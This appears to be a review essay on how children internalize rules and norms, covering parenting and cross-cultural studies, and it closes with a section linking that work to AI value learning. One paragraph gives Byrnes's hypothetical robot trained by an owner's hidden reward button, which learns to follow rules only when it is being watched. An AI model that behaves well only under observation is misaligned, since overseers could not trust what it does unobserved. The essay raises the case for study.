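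In the 2002 study, Kochanska observed 74 children with their mothers four times between 14 and 45 months of age. At 56 months, she measured the children's moral selves and internalization of rules. The results fit her model for prohibitions but not for chores, and only for boys. Boys who had willingly obeyed prohibitions had stronger moral selves, which predicted better conduct.

The link appeared only in boys, half of a sample of 74, so it is hard to interpret. Girls at the shelf were already more committed than boys, so they may have differed too little from one another to show a link, or the result for boys may be a fluke. Kochanska also measured the moral self and internalization at the same age, so a boy who tends to behave well could notice this and describe himself correctly without the description affecting his behavior.

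### Explaining, forcing and withdrawing affection

Children could see no reason why the toys on the shelf were off limits, but when a child has hurt someone, a parent can point to the victim. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways of responding. *Power assertion* is the use of force, threats or punishment. In *withdrawal of love*, the parent turns cold or says that she doesn't want to be near a child who behaves like that. *Induction* is explaining how an act affected someone else, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying because his knee hurts."

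Hoffman thought that almost every reprimand puts some pressure on the child. If there is too little, she doesn't listen. If there is too much, she becomes frightened or angry and thinks about what is happening to her instead of about the boy she pushed. A moderate amount gets her to listen to the explanation. She already tends to feel bad when someone cries, and now she learns that she caused the crying, which turns her distress into guilt. Later, she remembers that pushing hurts people but not who told her, so the idea feels like her own.

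This requires the child to feel distress and also to understand causes well enough to grasp "because you pushed him." Some researchers have tried to formally model the separate problem of how such a feeling becomes attached to an idea.

Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein tested the theory in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), a study of more than 400 seventh graders. Middle-class children whose mothers often used induction generally felt more guilt and were more considerate, while power assertion was associated with weaker moral development. Withdrawal of love showed no consistent pattern. The researchers found few such links among working-class children or for fathers' discipline.

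In a 1982 review, Gene Brody and David Shaffer counted how often studies had linked each method to stronger or weaker moral development. They counted 38 positive links and 6 negative ones for induction, 7 and 32 for power assertion, and 8 and 11 for withdrawal of love. The tally ignores the size of the effects, and nearly all the studies were correlational, so the child's behavior may have influenced the parent's method. For example, parents can explain things at length to a child who listens but may end up shouting at one who doesn't.

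An experiment by Leon Kuczynski avoids this problem, because the same adult dealt with all the children. In *Reasoning, Prohibitions, and Motivations for Compliance* (1983), he asked nine- and ten-year-olds to do a tedious job without looking at some attractive toys. Children who heard how disobeying would affect the experimenter followed the rule better when alone than those who heard how it would affect themselves, or who heard no reason. This shows that an explanation can strengthen one rule for a short time, but the experiment didn't test whether years of explanations build a conscience.

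Children also don't simply copy their parents' opinions. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) gave five moral dilemmas to mothers and their children aged three to six, 75 participants by the paper's count. As a group, the children answered much as the mothers did, but on any particular dilemma, a child was not reliably more likely than chance to agree with her own mother.

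The evidence on power assertion has become more complicated. Researchers agree that harsh treatment is harmful, but almost every parent of a toddler sometimes takes a toy away or speaks sharply. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, suggest that a child sees firm control as well meant if she trusts her parent and as hostile if she doesn't. They tested this in two groups of Iowa families.

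In the older group (102 families), observers scored how forcefully each parent controlled the child at four and a half. At eight, the children said how much they could rely on each parent. At 10 and 12, the researchers measured how much the children accepted adult values, how kind they were and how they responded to their parents. Forceful control predicted worse results only for children who had a less positive view of that parent.

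The researchers measured all of this in the younger group, of 200 families, when the children were four and a half. To learn how the children saw their parents, they had the children use dolls to finish stories in which a child disobeys a warning and gets hurt. One outcome was how much the child touched the forbidden toys during eight minutes alone. The pattern appeared again for mothers but not for fathers.

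Children of forceful parents saw them only slightly more negatively, if at all, so force and mistrust weren't just two measures of the same thing. But most of these parents were gentle, so the findings are little evidence about families with severe discipline.

### Mild threats and severe ones

Some of the best-known experiments on internalization also used forbidden toys but varied the threat. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (1963), Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith asked 22 preschoolers to rank five toys. The experimenter put the child's second favorite on a table, told her not to play with it and left for ten minutes. In the mild version he said he would be annoyed if she did. In the severe version he said he would be very angry, take all his toys away and never come back. Each child went through both versions on different days.

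None of the children touched the toy in either version. When they ranked the toys again after the mild threat, eight liked the forbidden toy less than before and four liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more.

Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their actions don't fit their attitudes and may change the attitudes to match. A child who faces a severe threat has an obvious reason to stay away from a toy she wants. A child who stays away after a mild threat has little reason to do so, and she can make sense of her behavior by deciding that the toy isn't so great. Psychologists call this an effect of *insufficient justification*.

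Jonathan Freedman looked for longer-lasting effects in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965). He forbade boys of about seven to ten to play with an impressive toy robot, using either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Weeks later, a different adult let them play with anything in the room. Most of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, but only about a third of those who had heard the mild one did. In other groups, the experimenter had stayed in the room the first time, so the boys had no real opportunity to disobey, and the severity of the threat made little difference later. This suggests that the mild threat had a lasting effect because the boys had resisted the temptation, and not just because the warning was gentler.

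These boys may only have lost interest in the robot, which isn't the same as adopting a rule. Mark Lepper's *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973) is more relevant because he tested children with a new temptation. About three weeks after second graders had obeyed a mild or severe threat about a toy, they played a game in which they could win a prize by lying about their scores. Those who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less. Lepper thought they had come to see themselves as children who resist temptation, which is close to Kochanska's idea of a moral self.

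Other laboratories repeated the finding that children came to like the toy less in the 1960s and 1970s, generally with small samples. Nobody seems to have repeated Freedman's or Lepper's delayed tests on a large enough scale to settle whether the effects are real. The nearest modern evidence is from adults and is discouraging. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion did shift toward the essay's position, but they shifted no more when free to refuse than when they had little choice, although the theory predicts a larger shift. Freedom to refuse has much the same role in that experiment as a mild threat has in the toy studies.

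A mild threat also has to work, and in these experiments nearly every child obeyed it. A child who ignores the warning and plays with the robot has no restraint to explain to herself, and may conclude that she is someone who takes what she wants.

### Fearful and fearless children

Children vary widely in how easily they become frightened. The Iowa researchers bring them into a room of odd objects, where a stranger encourages them to do things like put a hand into a black box covered in fake spider webs. Some children do it at once, while others stay close to their mothers.

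In the 2001 study, children who were more fearful at 22 months showed more committed compliance at the shelf, with correlations of .38 at that age and .39 at 33 months. Fear was unrelated to committed compliance during cleanups. This makes sense if fear helps a child to stop doing something but gives her no reason to start. Some of the restraint at the shelf may therefore come from anxiety.

Kochanska reasoned that fearful and fearless children should need different treatment. A quiet reprimand makes a fearful child uneasy enough to listen, but a fearless child hardly notices it. If her parents raise the pressure until she does, she gets angry and rejects the message, so she needs some other reason to cooperate, such as a relationship she values. Kochanska and Aksan report that, in more than one sample, gentle discipline predicted good conduct mainly in fearful children, while a secure attachment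 and a responsive mother predicted it mainly in fearless ones. The pattern also appeared when the researchers measured fearfulness by how strongly the skin's electrical activity changed in response to emotional material.

*Annual Research Review*, a 2025 review of early conduct problems, describes a study with a similar result. A mutually responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later problems only among children with more callous-unemotional traits, which often go with low fear.

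Most of this work comes from one laboratory, and findings that something works only for a certain kind of child often fail to replicate. Herbert and colleagues point out that in a large project to repeat psychology experiments, only 8 of 37 such findings held up, compared with 23 of 49 simpler ones. The Iowa team has repeated its own result more often than most teams, but mainly with White families who volunteered.

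### Who influences whom

Parents and children usually share genes as well as a home. A mother who rarely loses her temper may pass on a calm disposition, and her child might then have followed the rules however she had disciplined him. To separate the effects of genes and parenting, Hyde, Waller and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adopted children in *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*. Children whose biological mothers had a history of more antisocial behavior showed more callous-unemotional behavior at 27 months, although they had little or no contact with them. But children whose adoptive mothers responded to them with more praise and encouragement showed less of this behavior, and the inherited risk had less effect on them. Both genes and parenting therefore seem to matter.

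Identical twins allow another test because differences between them can't come from inherited genes. In *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) compared the twins in 227 pairs aged 6 to 11. The twin who received harsher or less warm parenting tended to have more callous-unemotional traits. But the parent may have been colder toward that twin because the child was already harder to like.

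Children affect how adults treat them. In 1986, Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney had mothers interact with their own sons and with other women's. Mothers gave more commands to the boys with serious conduct problems, and were more negative with them, whether or not their own sons had such problems. Kochanska and Aksan report that forceful mothers had children with weaker consciences even when they controlled for children's defiance, but this removes only the part of the child's influence that their measures of defiance captured.

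### What happens when researchers change the parenting

Only an experiment can show directly that changing parents' behavior changes their children's behavior. *Promoting Compliance in Children Referred to Child Protective Services* (2020) describes a trial with 101 parents and infants referred to child protection services. The parents went through either a short program called Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up (ABC) or a comparison program.

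At about age three, children whose parents had gone through ABC complied significantly better than the others. The parents' greater sensitivity, measured a month after the program ended, accounted for part of the difference. This is good evidence that parenting affects obedience, but the researchers did not measure guilt or conscience.

The Iowa team ran a trial that measured committed compliance itself. In *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families*, Kochanska, Kim and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 186 low-income mothers of toddlers to two groups. One group learned to let the child lead the play and to avoid commands, teaching and criticism. The other group played as they normally did. Both groups were to play with their children every day for about ten weeks.

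The researchers then observed the children at the forbidden shelf and subtracted the share of noncompliance from the share of committed compliance. In the group with child-led play, the average score rose from .55 before the program to .66 just after it and .73 six months later. In the other group, it rose from .48 to .68 and then .70. The special training therefore made little difference, although only the children with child-led play continued to improve significantly after the program. In a separate study of better-off families who received no program, scores barely changed between 25 and 38 months. Daily play of any kind may have helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign any families to go without it.

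Kim and colleagues report on 118 of the children at age seven. An experimenter asked each child to assemble a puzzle inside a box by touch alone, then left for three minutes. The child could easily cheat by looking in from the other side. Mothers also rated their children's callous-unemotional traits, including lack of guilt. The two groups didn't differ on either measure. With roughly 59 children in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The families who came back had also faced less hardship than those who dropped out. Mothers and children in both groups had spent those ten weeks playing together, so the follow-up compares two styles of play and can't show whether the time together affected the children's consciences.

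## How children take up the norms of their group

The mothers in the Iowa studies told their children which toys to leave alone, but children also learn many norms that nobody states. To learn one, a child has to notice that people do something a certain way and also conclude that they *should*. Over the past two decades, psychologists have studied how children reach that conclusion, often by having a puppet do things wrong in front of the children.

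### A puppet that plays wrong

A child may act in line with a rule without knowing that it exists. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, give the example of a toddler who happens to push a pawn one square forward on a checkerboard. Objecting when someone else breaks the rule is stronger evidence that she knows it, especially if she has nothing to gain from objecting.

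Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds in Germany. In one task, an experimenter pushed a block across a foam board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter, and called this "daxing." She also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated that as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet named Max said he was going to dax, then tilted the board. In a control version, the experimenter presented both actions as equally acceptable, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. He then tilted the board as before, but in this version it was not a mistake.

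Children of both ages objected more when Max made a mistake. Three-year-olds often appealed to the rule, with protests like "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds mostly gave orders, such as "Take the stick!", which could also express a personal preference.

In a second experiment, three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and then Max used the blocks to build something. The children protested if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. They seem to have understood that the rules applied only to players.

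*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, so these studies provide limited evidence about how children learn norms. The objection has some merit, since a person who tilts the board isn't daxing at all, while a person who cuts in line is still buying groceries. But three-year-olds also protest when a puppet destroys someone's property, so their protests aren't limited to mistakes in games.

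### One confident act

The experimenter in the daxing study named the game and showed which move was wrong. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left out these hints. In their study, 64 three-year-olds watched an adult do something odd with unfamiliar objects, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction cup. He either handled the objects as if he knew them well or looked puzzled and seemed to improvise. He also either made eye contact and used the child's name, or sat at another table and ignored the child. Max then did something different with the objects.

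Each child did four tasks of this kind. The number who protested at least once, out of 16 in each group, was:

| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 | 9 |
| Adult ignored the child | 14 | 8 |

The adult's confidence made a large difference, but it didn't matter whether he was addressing the child. This is evidence against the theory of *natural pedagogy*, which holds that signals such as eye contact lead children to assume that what they see is general knowledge.

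When Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which children had copied the adult fully, the children still protested more often after a confident act (70 percent of the time) than after an improvised one (42 percent). This restriction matters because children copied the confident adult more closely, so they might have protested only because Max did something different from what they had just done.

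In a later experiment, an adult took junk out of a trash bag and did something with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. Three-year-olds protested when someone else later handled the junk differently, unless the adult had made his own action look accidental. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* calls children of this age "promiscuous normativists." Similarly, when children hear that most members of an invented group called Hibbles wear red, they conclude that a new Hibble should wear red too.

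*Rethinking Norm Psychology* questions whether the protests are about norms. A child who has seen one person do something once has no evidence about what her group does or approves of. She may simply dislike the surprise, and say "No!" or "must" because she has learned that these words get people to change what they are doing. This explanation fits the eight or nine children in each group who protested after an improvised act fairly well. But children saw the same movement whether the adult was confident or not, so Max's action should have been equally unfamiliar either way. The skeptic would have to add that a confident adult creates a stronger expectation, which is possible.

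Children also change their own behavior to fit a convention. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds at a pretend tea party chose the items they wanted to use, then heard someone recommend others. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what people always use than when the speaker expressed a personal preference. Even after hearing what people always use, they conformed only 28 percent of the time. They did so whether the speaker was an adult or a child, although Piaget would have expected them to defer mainly to the adult.

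### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call *overimitation*. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes a study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in which a demonstrator mixed useful actions with useless ones. Chimpanzees left out the useless actions when they could see how the task worked, but three- and four-year-olds copied everything. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who, after seeing a demonstration, twisted a pin 161 times even though it did nothing.

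One explanation for overimitation is that children misunderstand which actions cause the result. They may assume that whatever an adult does deliberately is necessary, or they may copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, one study found less overimitation when the adult used different tools for the useful and useless steps, perhaps because children could then judge each step separately. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults overimitated even when they didn't know they were in an experiment and weren't interacting with the demonstrator, so they can't have been copying to please a researcher.

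Schmidt and Rakoczy think children copy the useless step because they see it as part of how one does the activity. As evidence, they note that children protest when someone gets the same result without it. But a child who believed the step was necessary would protest too, just as children correct Max when he forgets a tool he needs. Better evidence is that children leave out the useless step when the aim is efficiency rather than following a convention. They would keep it if they thought the result depended on it. Adults also copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, although they presumably understand causes better.

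Both explanations are probably right some of the time. A child who copies a step because she wrongly thinks it has an effect should drop it once she learns that it does nothing, but a child who thinks the step is a convention would not have that reason to stop.

### Eight societies and a box of blocks

Until recently, research on how children enforce conventions covered only middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, three urban (in Germany, Argentina and India) and five rural (in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina). Half the children learned from a video to sort wooden blocks by color, and half learned to sort them by shape. One child then watched another sort. In some pairs, the two had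 learned different rules but didn't know it, so the child sorting seemed to the watcher to be doing it wrong.

Watchers intervened about three and a half times as often in these pairs as when both children had learned the same rule. The estimated difference was in the same direction in all eight societies, though it was uncertain in Leipzig, where children intervened least. Hai||om children in Namibia intervened most. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the smallest effect among the Hai||om, who were hunter-gatherers until recently and tolerate a good deal of disobedience from children. Every child sorted first with a partner who had learned the same rule, so some of the increase may be due to children growing bolder.

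Children in the five rural communities gave orders such as "don't do it" more often than they stated the rule, while city children did both about equally. In the daxing study, orders counted as weaker evidence that a child understood the norm. But rural children, like city children, objected mainly when the rule seemed to be at stake, so they may just have learned a different way of objecting.

Twenty of the 188 players switched to their watcher's rule, and those watchers had intervened an average of 22 times, compared with 9 in the other pairs.

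### When sharing has a price

A child loses almost nothing by correcting someone's sorting, but in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015), children had to give up their own treats to reject a division. The study tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between the two children, and one of them could accept the division or reject it. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some divisions were equal, and others gave one child four treats and the other child one.

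Children in all seven countries came to reject getting one treat when the other child would get four. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in a Maya community in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject getting four treats when the other child would get one, and they began to do so several years later.

A child who turns down the smaller share may be acting from rivalry, since she gives up one treat to deprive the other child of four. Turning down the larger share looks more like following a norm of fairness, though an older child might do it to protect her reputation. Blake and colleagues think turning down the larger share depends more on culture than turning down the smaller one. They note that the Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which may have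 spread Western ideas of fairness. Their sample included no foragers or herders. Children who keep the larger share at 12 may also start to reject it as adults.

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied 326 children and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers and herders. When sharing left them with less, children in every society became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children began to behave more like the adults around them. When children could share without giving anything up, they grew steadily more generous with age, and societies differed little.

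*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) examined why the divergence comes at this age by studying how children in eight societies responded to new norms about sharing. Children's responsiveness developed in much the same way in every society, and as it increased in middle childhood, sharing began to vary between societies. Among adults, what others in their society considered right predicted how much they shared. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies and found that they also began to punish on behalf of others in middle childhood.

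Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) review such studies in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* and put the start of the divergence at around ages 7 to 10. Yet children enforce simple rules at age three. The gap makes sense if knowing a norm is easier than following it at a personal loss. American preschoolers know that people should share equally, but they are reluctant to do so when it leaves them worse off.

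These results suggest that children everywhere develop a readiness to pick up norms, and that they learn from their own society what the costly norms require. But comparing societies can't show whether the readiness is inborn, because children in every society grow up with norms, among people who approve of some things and disapprove of others. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval could pass on norms without any specialized mechanism for learning them.

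### Insiders and outsiders

A child can take up a norm without knowing what it is for, as the three-year-olds did with the snail shell. She can therefore learn useful customs that nobody around her can explain, and pointless or cruel ones just as easily. Researchers can't ethically teach children a cruel norm to see whether they adopt it, so the evidence about cruelty comes mostly from studies of group bias.

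Children favor their own group from an early age. According to research that Lew-Levy and colleagues review, German 14-month-olds are more likely to imitate someone who speaks their own language, and American preschoolers give more to children whose armbands match their own, even when an experimenter has assigned the colors at random. Children also pick up dislikes that nobody has stated. In one experiment, American children who saw someone behave coldly toward a stranger came to dislike the stranger and the stranger's friends. A meta-analysis of more than 45,000 parent-child pairs found a moderate correlation between parents' and children's attitudes toward other groups, though living in the same place could explain some of it.

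Children care somewhat about what a norm requires. Swiss second graders followed suggested norms about sharing with insiders and outsiders when the norms were equitable. Most preschoolers condemn hitting even when an adult permits it, and Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children apply moral norms, but not conventions, equally to insiders and outsiders. Children would therefore probably resist a norm of open violence more than a norm of keeping away from certain people, which they can follow without seeing anyone get hurt.

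Children can learn to cooperate with outsiders in the same way. Lew-Levy and colleagues worked in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live alongside each other and exchange meat, labor and crops. By middle childhood, children had learned the norms for sharing both within their own group and with the other group. The researchers had expected them to learn their own group's norms first, because children don't usually take part in exchanges with the other group until adolescence. When the researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share, the Bandongo mostly described instruction, while the BaYaka mostly described watching and copying other people.

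## How an inborn reward can attach to a learned concept

A four-year-old breaks a bowl while her mother is out of the room, and admits it when her mother comes back. If she does this because she thinks she should tell the truth, and not because her mother would find out anyway, something in her brain must make telling the truth attractive or lying unpleasant. The genome can build circuits for hunger because an empty stomach is much the same in every body. Many people also come to care about honesty, even though it is a concept that each child has to put together from what she happens to see and hear.

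Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described the difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). To make people want honesty directly, the genome would have to build a circuit that switches on when a person thinks about honesty. But the concept forms during the person's lifetime, probably in a place that no one could predict, so the genome can't wire the circuit to it. Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but doesn't know before training where in the network the concept "tree" will be.

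The genome can wire a circuit to the senses because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner does not object to an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

Concepts may also end up in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Blind people would then lose whatever concern for others the circuit produced. This is a good argument against a circuit tied to one location, but it doesn't rule out every other design. Turner put the chance that evolution had found a way around the problem at under 4 percent, and later at 8 and then 3 percent.

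One critic thought evolution had solved the problem many times, and pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing moving nearby. This is nearly always its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognize her in particular. A crude detector can therefore guide learning toward the right concept, though a chick can also imprint on a human or a glider. Turner accepts this, but notes that the chick can see its trigger. He couldn't think of a similar trigger for "someone is cheating me." Honesty is just as hard to detect, because a lie can sound just like the truth.

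What a child can see and hear is how other people react, and most attempts to solve the puzzle start there.

### A caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied a simulated learner whose caregiver rewards it for a while and then disappears. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot for free, but each step forward costs it 0.045 points. While the caregiver is present, the learner gets 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square. It tries to maximize

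U = Rₑ + Rₛ

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment and Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver. Later points count slightly less than earlier ones.

Ignoring that small discount, a green square four steps away is worth 0.4 − (4 × 0.045) = 0.22 points. Once the caregiver has gone, the same trip is worth −0.18 points, while spinning on the spot is worth 0. An ordinary learner whose caregiver stayed became almost as good at the task as possible. When the caregiver instead left halfway through, after 6,000 rounds, the learner's performance quickly dropped to zero, because it was still learning and found that going to the green square no longer brought a reward.

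Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, which used the caregiver's past rewards to predict how much reward any action would bring. When the caregiver was absent, these predictions replaced the missing rewards:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, and Rᵢ is the internal reward that the second network predicts. With this addition, the learner reached the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The second network learned only from rewards given while the caregiver was present. If it had also been trained on zero rewards during her absence, it would have learned to predict zero, and the behavior would have disappeared anyway.

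The internal reward also helped the learner with harder problems. After training with a caregiver on grids with one obstacle, it practiced alone on grids with five obstacles. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not reliably worse than a copy that still received her rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that predicting the reward for a single step is easier than planning a whole route. A child might similarly know what would please her mother in a new situation before she knows how to do it.

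In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, so the learner had to carry it out of the way. Learners with the second network kept helping after the caregiver left, while those without it stopped.

Internalization failed when the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward went up, but the learner reached the green square less often because it had found loops on the grid that the network mistakenly scored as good. A child who has noticed only that her mother likes to hear "sorry" might likewise say it often without changing how she behaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also note that a real caregiver would probably praise the helper for moving the boulder, without waiting for the other player to arrive. Their learner would then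 treat moving boulders as the goal.

If children learn this way, plenty of consistent feedback about a rule should make them follow it more reliably when alone. It would count against the model if feedback made no difference. The model doesn't explain why toddlers in the experiment on rewards kept helping when they had received neither toys nor praise. The Iowa studies also suggest that the amount of feedback isn't the only thing that matters, since only committed compliance predicted how well children behaved alone.

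The model also leaves out much of the original puzzle. The caregiver's approval is a number that already counts as reward for the learner, whereas a child has to recognize a smile or a sentence as approval and care about it. The green square is also directly visible. The simulation therefore shows how a reward can outlast the person who gave it, but not how it becomes attached to something as hard to see as honesty.

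### What the child was thinking

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*, also from 2022, deals with this problem more directly. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a person for whom seeing a friend smile triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. In time, the friend's presence alone makes the person want to spend time together. Pope and Turner call this kind of influence a *shard*. A person has many shards, and several may push the person toward or away from a plan at once.

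The girl with the bowl might come to value honesty through repeated rewards. She is frightened, thinks of telling her mother, tells her and gets a hug. The reward strengthens whatever was active in her mind just before, including the fear, the bowl and the idea of telling. On another day, she admits to losing a mitten, and later she tells her father about some spilled milk. The objects and people vary, but the idea of telling the truth is there each time, so the rewards strengthen it most. The genome doesn't have to specify where the concept is, because the reward strengthens it wherever it is.

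The child's thoughts therefore matter as much as her actions. If she confessed because she thought her mother would find out, the hug strengthens that calculation. Two children could receive the same praise for the same confession and acquire different values. Values should also apply unevenly at first, since each one forms in particular situations. This fits the finding that, after 14 months, children's willingness to leave forbidden toys alone was almost unrelated to their willingness to tidy up.

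*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context matches what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that could make values less tied to particular situations. For example, if a father explains that hiding the pieces of a bowl is a kind of lying, his daughter may change her behavior in many situations without being rewarded in any of them. The theory also has trouble explaining the three-year-olds who protested about the snail shell, because they had seen one adult do one odd thing and nobody had rewarded them. Pope and Turner could reply that the children already had a habit of correcting people. The theory would have a bigger problem if a single explanation often led children to adopt values that required sacrifice, even when they had never been rewarded for anything similar.

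It is also unclear why a shard should last. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that the brain never stops learning, so a desire that no longer predicts reward soon fades. A girl whose honesty stops earning hugs should lose interest in it, just as the simulated learner lost interest in the green square. Byrnes thinks something must keep supplying the reward for the desire to last.

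### Rewards from people who aren't there

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, acquires all of a person's knowledge during her lifetime. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies and produces the rewards. It can detect simple patterns, such as a face, a voice or something that skitters like a spider, but it contains no concept of a bowl or a lie.

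Byrnes thinks that *short-term predictors* connect inborn reactions to learned concepts. These are parts of the brain that learn which thoughts go with which reactions. When a spider runs across the floor, the steering subsystem gives a person a jolt of alarm and forces her attention onto the spider, so the predictor links the jolt to the concept of a spider rather than to whatever she was daydreaming about. Afterwards, she feels the jolt even if someone just tells her that a spider is behind her. In Byrnes's example, the predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees, so imagining spiders doesn't weaken the link.

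He suggests that people respond to one another's feelings in a similar way. When a girl notices her mother's face, her steering subsystem registers that she is thinking about a person, and for a fraction of a second it turns her attention away from her own bodily sensations. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is probably her mother's, or what she takes to be her mother's. Her steering subsystem can then react to her mother's distress without understanding what caused it. Roughly, Byrnes proposes that

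reward = (friend or enemy) × (how much the person matters) × (how pleased the person seems)

where a friend counts as positive and an enemy as negative.

Two of the resulting rewards matter for moral development. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see her suffer. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant when a friend is happy with *you*. Byrnes thinks both come from the same circuit, which responds strongly to eye contact. Someone looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you, so the circuit often fires when her feelings are about you.

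Because the predictors respond to thoughts, the other person doesn't have to be there. The girl with the bowl can imagine how her mother would feel about a lie, and feel bad at once. Once she has learned that her mother admires honesty, the thought of being honest can bring a reward even when her mother will never know. The predictors serve much the same function as the second network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation.

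In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes contrasts approval reward with an ordinary reward. Suppose an owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting her to *notice* it following the rules, which gives it no reason to follow them unobserved. A person's approval reward still operates when she hides what she does, because it depends on her own thoughts about what she is doing.

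Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, but he calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best." Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

Byrnes's theory still makes fairly specific predictions. Children should care most about the approval of people who matter to them, which fits the evidence that a good early relationship with a parent predicts a stronger conscience. Children who react weakly to other people should adopt fewer values from the same parents. The theory also implies that social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. A child should therefore mind lying because of how the other person feels or would feel, not simply because that person believes something false. Finding children who develop a normal conscience despite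 having no emotional response to approval or distress would count against the theory.

Approval probably isn't the only reward involved. A child who wanted only approval should have preferred to help in person, yet the two-year-olds in the pupil study seemed just as relieved when somebody else helped. Sympathy reward explains this, but sympathy doesn't always make a child help, because she can also relieve her discomfort by looking away. Byrnes thinks approval reward is part of what stops people from looking away, since they like to think of themselves as people others would admire for their kindness.

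A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's essay on approval reward, pointed out that it explains why people follow norms but not why they first began to enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes answered that people get angry at anyone who keeps them from getting what they want, as when one sister wants pizza and the other insists on sushi, and that others learn to read anger as a sign of what a person cares about. A child who admires someone honest can then show that she values honesty too by getting angry at a liar. If Byrnes is right, children must have learned to read anger this way by age three, when they already object to harmless mistakes in a game.

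### Values that come from language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, gives inborn rewards a smaller role. He thinks human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, only loosely connected to drives such as hunger. As a child learns to predict what people will say, she also learns which acts they call good or bad. People talk about right and wrong so much that a concept like honesty becomes prominent in her world model before it has much emotional force.

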